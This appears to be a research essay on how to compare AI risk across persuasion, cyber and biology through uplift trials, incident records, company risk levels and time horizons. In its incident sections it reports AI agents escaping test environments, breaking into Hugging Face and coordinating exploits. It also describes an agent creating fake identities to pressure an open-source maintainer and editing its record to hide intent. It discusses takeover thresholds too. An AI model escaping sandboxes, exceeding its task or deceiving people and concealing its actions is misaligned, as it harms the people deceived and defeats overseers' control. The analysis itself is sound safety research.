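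The control group matters as much as the AI group. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, including the AI summaries in search engines. They also blocked email and messaging, and let people read forums but not post questions. Someone outside a trial could ask a friend who knows biology, or use an AI model from last year. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, novices received the published paper the task was based on, which the researchers think probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

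Companies' rules also use different baselines. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, and OpenAI's rules, as Anterola and colleagues quote them, use those available in 2021. If 10% of people succeed with only the internet, 20% with last year's AI and 24% with a new one, the new model's uplift is 2.4x against the internet and 1.2x against last year's AI.

The 2.4 figure measures how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do, and the 1.2 figure measures how much one more release would add. But if the control group's tools keep pace with AI progress, measured uplift can stay close to 1 for years while the share of people who succeed keeps growing. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes harder to recreate over time, since researchers can't easily give people in 2026 the internet of 2021.

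### Harmless materials and missing stages

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing these weapons, and no ethics committee would approve making one to test whether an AI helped. Researchers use substitute materials instead. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the novices produced a type of virus that does not cause disease. They gave informed consent and had safety training, and the researchers did not need to deceive them. An advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts also considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous.

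Biology trials can use a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one, but persuasion researchers have no such substitute because they want to measure a person's real belief, so the rules limit what they may do to people. As a result, we don't know whether a mild change of opinion in a persuasion study predicts a dangerous one, or whether skill with a harmless virus in a biology trial carries over to a dangerous virus.

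The trials also cover only part of the work. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately, so participants did not have to combine them into one project. The expert trials ended with a written document, and Anthropic warns that a large gap would remain between a perfect protocol and carrying it out. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and find that most tests focus on those that depend mainly on information. The later, physical stages, where the potential for harm is greatest, have no agreed AI tests. Large gains on the early stages may do little to raise the overall chance of success if the later ones remain very difficult, which is why risk models multiply the chances of success at each stage.

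Finally, nobody can show that a higher VCT score or a larger uplift has gone with more successful attacks. Anterola and colleagues point out that the modern record of sophisticated biological attacks is practically empty, whereas cyber researchers can compare their estimates with records of actual breaches. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would go with a twofold rise in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an informed guess, and it suggests that they didn't expect risk to rise in proportion to uplift.

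### What uplift leaves out about a takeover

Uplift compares what people do with an AI to what they could have done without it. That comparison suits a company deciding whether its product would help a criminal. For a misaligned AI that needed people to do physical work, the relevant measure would be how often people following its instructions succeed, even if they could have done as well with a search engine. In Hong and colleagues' trial, that would be the 5.2% of the AI group who finished the core tasks.

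Human partners seem to add little to the planning itself. In Anthropic's trial, five protocols that Mythos Preview produced without a biologist had 4.0 critical failures on average, compared with 4.3 when biologists used it.

The 5.2% could underestimate or overestimate what an AI could achieve through novices. The participants had to think of what to ask, and many never showed the AI a picture of their results. An AI directing the work could give instructions unprompted, demand photographs and check each stage before allowing the next. But the novices had a laboratory, the right materials somewhere in the inventory, and pay for eight weeks of attendance, and an AI would have to arrange all of these without attracting attention.

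## Incident records: what has happened outside tests

Real events could in principle allow a comparison that tests do not, because thefts, manipulated elections and epidemics all cause damage that people could add up. To do so, they would have to notice each event, trace it to an AI and know how many similar attempts had failed.

### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained broader access rights, moved from system to system and took information that helped them cheat on the test. Weeks earlier, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. OpenAI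 patched the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in.

Anthropic disclosed similar cases nine days after OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, so a count of AI break-ins made in June would have missed them.

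The Hugging Face case shows that AI can use the skills it displays in a cyber range on a working company's systems. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many real networks agents tried and failed to enter.

These break-ins were also far smaller than anything that would threaten a government. *Threat Modeling*, a collection of risk studies from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on the US power grid. A catastrophic attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Past attacks are therefore a poor guide to how close anyone is to carrying out a catastrophic one.

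### What the loss figures count

Money is the most obvious common unit for real events, and cybercrime has the best financial records of the three domains. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes complaints from victims mostly in the United States, received 859,532 complaints and recorded $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses for 2025.

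Few of these losses came from the kind of attack that a cyber range simulates.

| Crime type, 2025 | Reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million |
| Romance and similar confidence tricks | $929 million | $19 million |
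| Data breaches at organisations | $435 million | $4 million |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 |
| Malware | $19 million | $1 million |
| All types, including those not listed | $20,877 million | $893 million |

The FBI attributes 85% of all losses to online fraud. The five types it groups as cyber threats (data breaches, ransomware, malware, networks of hijacked computers and the theft of phone numbers) account for $518 million, or 2.5% of losses. Adding breaches of individuals' personal data, which the FBI lists separately, would raise the share to about 9%.

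Most recorded "cybercrime" works by deceiving people. In the costliest type, cryptocurrency investment fraud, a criminal befriends the victim online, shows them fake profits and encourages them to invest more. If this kind of deception counted as persuasion, persuasion would account for far more of the money lost than hacking, both across all complaints and among those that mention AI.

But that ranking is weak evidence about AI. The ransomware figure usually leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no amount, so the FBI calls the total artificially low. The AI column depends on victims noticing that AI was used. Someone may recognise a faked celebrity video, but a company whose files have been locked can't easily tell whether an AI wrote the malicious code. The FBI thinks many fraud victims don't notice the AI either. In both kinds of crime, a human criminal usually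 chose the target and collected the money.

The complaints cover only a fraction of the damage. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their total combines about $200 billion that individuals lose directly, $200 billion that businesses lose or spend on recovery, and $100 billion in further spending on defence. They scaled up the first two amounts from a US survey of individuals and a UK survey of businesses. The total leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and harm to national security.

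They also show how much an estimate based on complaints depends on one unknown, the share of crimes that victims report. The US economy is a little over a quarter of the world's, so if 10% of losses reach the FBI, the 2024 figure implies

$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 ≈ $631 billion

worldwide. If 90% of losses reach it, the same calculation gives about $70 billion.

Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could directly detect a modest increase caused by AI. A 20% rise would add $100 billion a year, which is small compared with the width of their interval. It would also be hard to spot in the FBI's series, because reported losses there have grown by 21% to 49% every year since 2021. The researchers suggest looking for other signs, such as AI-written code in malware samples, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, or changes in whom fraud gangs hire.

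### Influence campaigns

For political persuasion, the nearest equivalent to the FBI's data is reports by AI developers and social networks about covert campaigns they have shut down. In *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (May 2024), OpenAI described five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models, mostly to write or translate posts and comments. Meta also investigated the Israeli campaign and reported removing 510 Facebook and 32 Instagram accounts.

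Counts like these measure how much a campaign produced. OpenAI also graded each campaign on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he became an OpenAI investigator. Its six categories range from campaigns that stay in one community on one platform to those that prompt a policy response or a call for violence. None of the five campaigns scored above 2, and OpenAI found no sign that its models had brought them a meaningfully larger audience.

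The Breakout Scale is ordinal and mainly measures how far a message travels. A campaign could reach millions of people without changing anyone's mind, or convince everyone in a small group and stay in the lowest category. Measuring the effect on opinion would require a control group, which a company that deletes a network of fake accounts normally doesn't have. Some of the followers the company counts may also be fake.

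The low scores are reasonable evidence that those five campaigns achieved little, but weak evidence about how persuasive current AI is. The campaigns predate the models that out-argued champion debaters, and investigators can only grade the campaigns they catch.

### Biology's nearly empty record

Biological attacks are too rare to calculate a useful rate. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no confirmed casualties. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, and no attacker is known to have started an epidemic with a contagious disease since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

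With so few cases, several quiet years tell us almost nothing about AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sophisticated attack happens once in 50 years without AI and that AI doubles the rate. Over four years we would then expect 0.16 attacks, and the chance of seeing none would be

e^(−0.16) ≈ 85%

If AI had no effect, the chance of seeing no such attacks in four years would be 92%. Even if AI made them ten times as frequent, the chance would be 45%.

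Financial losses and deaths from ordinary outbreaks can't replace the missing data, because they don't show how often people try to cause outbreaks. An epidemic's origin may also be disputed for years, so investigators could know exactly how many people had died and still not know whether the event belonged in the incident record.

### A cyberattack that depended on persuasion

Comparing the domains by counting events assumes each event belongs to one of them. The clearest counterexample comes from the July 2026 tests at the UK AI Security Institute that ended in unauthorised action against real people.

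AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models, which the institute used to compare two cyber ranges. Agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' safeguards were off, as usual in AISI's cyber tests. In 10 runs, an agent acted outside the task on the live internet. Staff catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

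In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, where anyone can propose changes but a human maintainer must approve them. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

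The same failed attack could correctly be recorded as a cyber failure or as a failed attempt to persuade someone. It needed both working code and a maintainer's consent, so its chance of success was roughly the product of the two probabilities. With invented numbers, if the code would work 90% of the time and the maintainer would agree 10% of the time, the attack would succeed 9% of the time. Perfect code would raise that only to 10%, while doubling the chance of agreement would raise it to 18%. If the attack had succeeded, it would have counted as a cyber incident, although persuasion was the main obstacle.

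Financial crime can also combine hacking and deception. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get an employee to send money, sometimes after breaking into a real email account. Lukosiute and colleagues include fraud in their total partly because criminals often use stolen personal data to deceive people later. The hacker's skill then affects how much the fraudster steals, so no one can neatly divide the loss between hacking and deception.

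The AISI case also has a known number of attempts, which most incident records lack. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This is still a shaky estimate of its propensity because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task, though agents also broke out of the task when they had what they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

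The agent had no instructions for or against deceiving people. An agent trying to finish a hacking task may therefore turn to persuasion when a person is in the way, whichever capability its testers meant to measure.

### What an absence of incidents can show

The number of successes that reach a public record depends on three things:

recorded successes ≈ attempts × chance of success × chance that someone records the success

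The record of biological attacks is short mainly because very few people have attempted one. Influence campaigns are common, but almost nobody measures whether they change opinions. Cybercrime has many attempts and visible losses, so it would have the fullest record even if AI were equally capable in all three domains.

More searching also produces more recorded incidents. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for behaviour it had missed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) warns that growth in incident records is not the same as growth in incidents.

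The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI could break into a real company's systems by July 2026. To conclude that AI reached this level in cyber before it reached a comparable one in biology, we would also need evidence that it had not reached the biological level by then. A lack of biological attacks would be good evidence of that only if capable attackers had tried with AI's help and failed. There are hardly any known attempts, so AI's biological ability could be well below that level or already above it.

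No AI has taken lasting control of a society, but one that had crossed a takeover threshold might not have tried. If more AIs have had both the motive and the opportunity to try, the lack of takeovers is stronger evidence that AI is still below that threshold. Nobody knows how many have had either.

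## Company risk levels as a shared ranking

AI companies' safety rules already rank persuasion, cyber and biology together. A company deciding whether to release a model can't wait for a shared unit of measurement, so it sorts each danger into a few named levels and sets consequences for each level.

### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats. The table condenses the definitions for three of them. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a system, and a hardened target is a well-protected system.

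| Level | Persuasion | Cyber | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Helps only with non-programming work, such as translation | About as useful as textbooks and search engines |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human-written content, or a conversation with an average person | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Gives experts meaningfully better help with a known threat |
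| High | As persuasive as "a country-wide change agent" | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | Lets an expert develop a novel threat, or someone with basic training create a threat |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Develops working exploits for all software without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone create a known one, or completes the whole process without human help |

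OpenAI rated persuasion by comparing the AI with human persuaders, cyber mostly by how much of an attack the AI could carry out alone, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk by who could use the AI's help. The same level in different categories shared only its consequences for release and development. OpenAI could release a model only if every category was Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if every category was High or lower.

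OpenAI's reasons also hint at a shared meaning. It said that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people so much effort, and that an AI would make everything up to its own level almost effortless to produce. The skill to carry out a cyberattack is likewise scarce. Each row could therefore stand for human skills of similar scarcity that AI makes easy to obtain. But OpenAI did not measure scarcity, and it called its thresholds "speculative".

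### Persuasion at Medium, then off the list

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rated the model borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. The overall rating was the highest of the four:

overall = max {cyber, CBRN, persuasion, autonomy} = max {Low, Low, Medium, Low} = Medium

To rate text persuasion, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but it was in three of twelve comparisons, just enough to meet a threshold OpenAI had set in advance. GPT-4o's spoken clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones. In hacking competitions, GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school tasks, none of the college tasks and 1% of the professional ones.

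Persuasion ranked first largely because of where OpenAI set the levels. Medium in persuasion meant matching ordinary human writing, whereas Medium in cyber meant substantially speeding up people who already attack computers. Most people can't solve any hacking puzzles, so GPT-4o might have reached Medium in cyber too if the standard had been an average person. Persuasion's lead over biology was also brief. METR records that o1-preview, released a month after the GPT-4o card, reached Medium in biology because it could help experts plan known biological threats.

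In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's recent models had reached Medium in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead rely on its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

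The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need solutions from society as a whole. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed, but it may have been the last, because manipulation usually works slowly and people can sometimes undo its effects.

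This reasoning is fairly convincing for the influence campaigns OpenAI had caught, which reached few people. It is much less convincing for the old Critical level, because harm on that scale would be severe and perhaps permanent. OpenAI had described that level as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". OpenAI could have kept only the upper levels for persuasion, as it did for biology and cyber, or moved persuasion to its new list of research categories, where it put nuclear risks. The long-range autonomy category on that list does include one element of persuasion, successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving an attacker access.

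Removing the persuasion ratings did not free any model for release, since a Medium rating had never blocked one. OpenAI also abolished the Low and Medium levels in the same update, so it would have stopped publishing Medium ratings for persuasion anyway. But OpenAI can no longer record when persuasion reaches High, because persuasion no longer has a High level.

The old definition would not settle the risk level for persuasion either. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, which puts it above the 2023 standard for Medium. To test for High, researchers would need to know how much a country-wide change agent changes a listener's views, which nobody has measured.

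### From High to Critical

The 2025 version has two levels. In general, High means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means that it creates a new kind of threat without a ready precedent.

| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, that enables them to create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and use of important flaws |
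| Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human help | Develops working exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |

OpenAI removed some levels and changed the meaning of others. In 2023, a model could reach Critical in cyber by writing exploits for all software projects. In 2025, exploits for "many" critical systems were enough, which is much easier to achieve. In biology, OpenAI made Critical harder to reach by dropping the 2023 clause covering models that let anyone create a known threat. The same word in a 2024 rating and a 2026 rating can therefore refer to different abilities.

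The table below lists the main decisions.

| Date | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o: persuasion Medium, all else Low | Test results against thresholds set in advance |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini: below High in biology and cyber | Test results reviewed by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent: treated as High in biology | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex: treated as High in cyber | Precaution |
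| September 2026 | Astra: Critical in cyber | Judgement after further tests |

OpenAI reported the April 2025 result in the first system card issued under the new framework. Three months later it treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cyber because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

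In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the company now believed Astra met it. Of the three most recent decisions, the one on Astra came closest to relying on a measured crossing of a threshold. But the threshold is described in words, so experts still had to judge whether Astra matched the description.

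### Why precautionary dates can be in the wrong order

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, confirms that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. It adds that some tests can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it is above one.

Precaution makes sense for safety, because adding safeguards too late could be much worse than adding them too early. But it makes the dates unreliable as a record of which capability came first. Suppose testers can estimate a model's capability only to within w points. If they act as soon as the top of that range reaches the threshold, and capability rises by r points a year, then on average

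date of designation ≈ date of actual crossing − w/r

A less precise test leads to an earlier designation. In an invented example, if capability rises by 10 points a year in both domains, and testers can measure biology to within 10 points and cyber to within 2, they would designate biology a year too early and cyber about two and a half months too early. If OpenAI's actual designations were early by these amounts, the real crossings would fall in July 2026 for biology and April 2026 for cyber, the reverse of the order in which OpenAI announced them.

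The true errors are unknown, but biology tests are probably less precise than cyber tests because testers can repeat a cyberattack far more cheaply than a laboratory trial. OpenAI's dates are good evidence of when the company began to take each danger seriously enough to act.

### Whether "High" means the same in each domain

OpenAI's general definition of High applies to both biology and cyber, but the detailed thresholds measure different things. The biology threshold compares novices using the model with novices using the tools available in 2021. The cyber threshold doesn't specify who is using the model or what they could have done without it.

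The High level also has different consequences in cyber and biology. Both require stronger security and safeguards against misuse, but cyber also requires protection against a misaligned model before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model able to act on its own for long periods and get past technical controls could undermine its ability to track every other risk. That is closer to a takeover than anything in the biology threshold, which concerns attacks by human terrorists. High in cyber and High in biology might therefore be at quite different distances from their takeover thresholds.

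Google DeepMind's levels come closer to a shared meaning. A model reaches the biology level, as METR quotes it, when it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.0 of the company's framework, from September 2025, applies the same test of added severe harm to cyber and harmful manipulation. The manipulation level describes a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

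With this wording, the three levels refer to the same kind of outcome. But someone still has to estimate the harm, and doing that from DeepMind's own manipulation experiments requires further assumptions.

Anthropic's levels distinguish between threats within one domain. In its older policy, CBRN-3 meant a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and CBRN-4 meant it could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic's 2026 system cards use CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. CB-2 is the more alarming level, but a model could in principle reach it first, for instance if it helped expert teams but was of little use to beginners. Persuasion has no equivalent levels, so Anthropic's ratings can't show whether a model is more advanced in persuasion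 or biology.

Different companies can also use the same word for different abilities. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known CBRN weapon. Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, a model that did only this would be rated High, though in 2023 OpenAI would probably have called it Critical.

### Shanghai's green, yellow and red zones

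Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts risk into three coloured zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine release with monitoring, and those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled release. Developers must suspend work on models in the red zone. The red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and the yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could contribute to one.

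The laboratory finished testing 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers in July 2025, and none crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone.

Shanghai's results resemble OpenAI's ratings of GPT-4o, with persuasion ahead of cyber, but the agreement is weak evidence that persuasion is closer to a takeover. Shanghai's tests counted a significant change of opinion as successful persuasion, and in some of them the model was persuading another AI. One of the cyber tests required a model to go from analysing a weakness to producing a working exploit by itself. Because partial success counts in persuasion but not in writing exploits, the persuasion line was at a level that most language models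 reach, unlike the cyber line.

Ratings within biology also depended on the test. Models were in the green zone for finding errors in laboratory procedures but in the yellow zone for hazardous biological knowledge.

The results are also old. The laboratory did not test the largest Anthropic or OpenAI models of that summer, and no model had yet completed "The Last Ones". The laboratory noticed that newer models scored worse on safety in both cyber and persuasion.

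### Harmful manipulation in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers all three domains without ranking them. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at decision-makers with a lot at stake, and manipulating decision-makers is especially relevant to a takeover.

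Measure 4.1, which METR reproduces, requires companies to define measurable tiers for each of these risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. But the companies write the tiers themselves, so the second tier for cyber need not be as dangerous as the second tier for biology.

OpenAI's governance framework, which serves as its public summary under the Code, has three tiers each for cyber and CBRN. The second and third tiers closely follow High and Critical. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but sets no tiers for it and describes OpenAI's approach to it as "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release is often a better way to handle manipulation than testing them beforehand.

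Monitoring public use suits influence campaigns, because their effect depends on whom they reach, which nobody can learn from a test before release. But it wouldn't catch a misaligned model that tried to persuade the company's own staff before release. A fuller version of the framework might contain tiers that the public summary leaves out, but outsiders can't currently use the framework to compare manipulation with the other risks.

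### Changes since October 2026

OpenAI's levels may soon change again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2025 levels still seem to apply.

OpenAI now handles persuasion partly through its Model Spec, which concerns how models tend to behave, whereas the old persuasion category rated what they could do. On 29 October OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

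In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use and then to public release. The reviews assess the model and its safeguards together, so whether a model advances depends on its safeguards as well as its capability level.

On 1 December OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would be based on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the n pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

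perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower one.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also computes its published values with internal code that outsiders can't check.

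Perplexity would put AI models on one scale, but not the dangers they pose. Because it measures text prediction, it could easily miss gains in persuasion from later training, like those in the *Science* study. A limit on perplexity might slow progress in persuasion, cyber and biology together, but it would not show which was closest to its takeover threshold.

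## Scales based on human performance, time and cost

Companies' risk levels depend on judgements about which abilities are equally serious. Testers could also base a common scale on measurements. They can compare an AI with human experts, estimate the length of the tasks it can finish, calculate how many times more likely people are to succeed with its help, or work out how much each success costs.

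### Comparison with human experts

Testers measure AI against human performance by giving the AI and skilled people the same task and reporting the gap in performance. In persuasion, the AI beat every group of human persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. In biology, the best models score more than twice the virologists' average on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The cyber evidence is weaker. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks on average. "Expert-level" describes the tasks, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 beats experts. To show that, testers would need the experts' pass rate under the same limits. The closest thing to a direct comparison is about speed. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve a task that AISI thought could take a human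 expert about 12 hours.

An AI's percentile, the share of human experts it beats, is hard to compare across domains because it depends on how much the experts differ from one another. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of individual human persuaders' effects, and none exceeded the AI's. The best individual scored 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI, and the researchers put the chance that a newly recruited persuader would beat the AI below 0.1%. The AI ranks so high partly because human persuaders differ so little, typically by less than a point within a group. In a field where experts differ widely, an AI would need a much larger lead over the average expert to reach the same percentile.

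A lead over experts is also weak evidence of how close an AI is to a takeover threshold, because champion debaters and expert hackers do not take over countries. Each of them can deal with only a few targets at a time, needs other people's cooperation and faces equally skilled opponents. The first limit does not apply to an AI, because its owner, or the AI itself, can run many copies.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Karnofsky asks what would happen if an AI matched a particular kind of human expert and could be copied and run at scale. This is a good reason to treat expert parity as a warning. But the danger would depend on how many copies there were, whom they could reach and how well they worked together, and a comparison with one expert measures none of these. The threshold for takeover could be below expert level for a million coordinated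 copies, or far above it for a single copy.

### Time horizon

To estimate a time horizon, testers first find out how long each task takes a skilled person. They then run the AI on all the tasks and fit a curve in which its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A common form is

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

where t is the human time for the task, h is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 4 hours and k is 1. The odds are 1:1 on a 4-hour task, 2:1 on a 2-hour task and 4:1 on a 1-hour task. Odds of 4:1 are an 80% chance, so this AI has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour.

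The UK AI Security Institute reports the 80% horizon for cyber tasks. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if it could use 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI then fitted an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date:

horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m/d)

where d is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI put d at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 each year and the second by 5.9. Starting from 16 minutes, a model would reach 8 hours after 39 months at the first rate and after 23 months at the second.

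Both projections were too slow. By May 2026, less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed every AISI task of 8 hours or more on every attempt. AISI does not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The trend up to February 2026 is fairly robust. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, which tested ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. In all of these results, task length doubled in less than six months, though AISI's estimate for long tasks depends on only six tasks.

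A time horizon is measured in the hours a human expert would need for a task, not the hours the AI takes. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, according to Help Net Security. The Jakarta Post reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be the time of its fastest run. These figures are all AI run times, so none of them is a time horizon.

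The time people need for a task measures its difficulty only if the task has a clear end, a skilled person will normally reach that end given enough time, and longer tasks are generally harder. Cyber tasks roughly meet these conditions, but persuasive conversations don't. A conversation ends when the listener wants to stop, and a debater with an extra hour might still fail to convince anyone.

Researchers could choose persuasion tasks with a yes-or-no result, such as getting a signature or recruiting an informant, and time how long skilled people take. But recruiting an informant may take months because the recruiter has to wait for the right moment. A refusal can also be final, whereas a hacker who fails can often try another way in. The measured time would therefore depend on the listener as much as on the persuader's skill.

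Laboratory tasks have clear endpoints, but part of their length is waiting for cells to grow, which takes a novice and an expert equally long. Testers could count only hands-on time, but a person would still do the work, so they would be measuring the time horizon of the person and the AI together. Written biology work comes closer to fitting a time-horizon scale, since Anthropic's graders estimated how long its crop-protection designs would have taken without AI. But nobody ran enough tasks of different lengths to find the length at which the success rate falls to 80%.

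Even if researchers measured time horizons in all three domains, a day of hacking and a day of persuading would not necessarily bring an AI equally close to a takeover.

### Uplift ratio

An uplift ratio of 2 can describe very different changes, as these invented figures show.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Extra successes per 100 people | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
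| 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 40 | 6 |

The second AI helps each person far more, but the first could still be more dangerous if many more people try. With 1,000 people in the first group and 10 in the second, the first AI adds 50 successes and the second adds 4. A rule that triggered safeguards when success rates doubled in any domain would treat the two AIs as equal. Comparing them requires knowing the starting success rates and the number of people trying.

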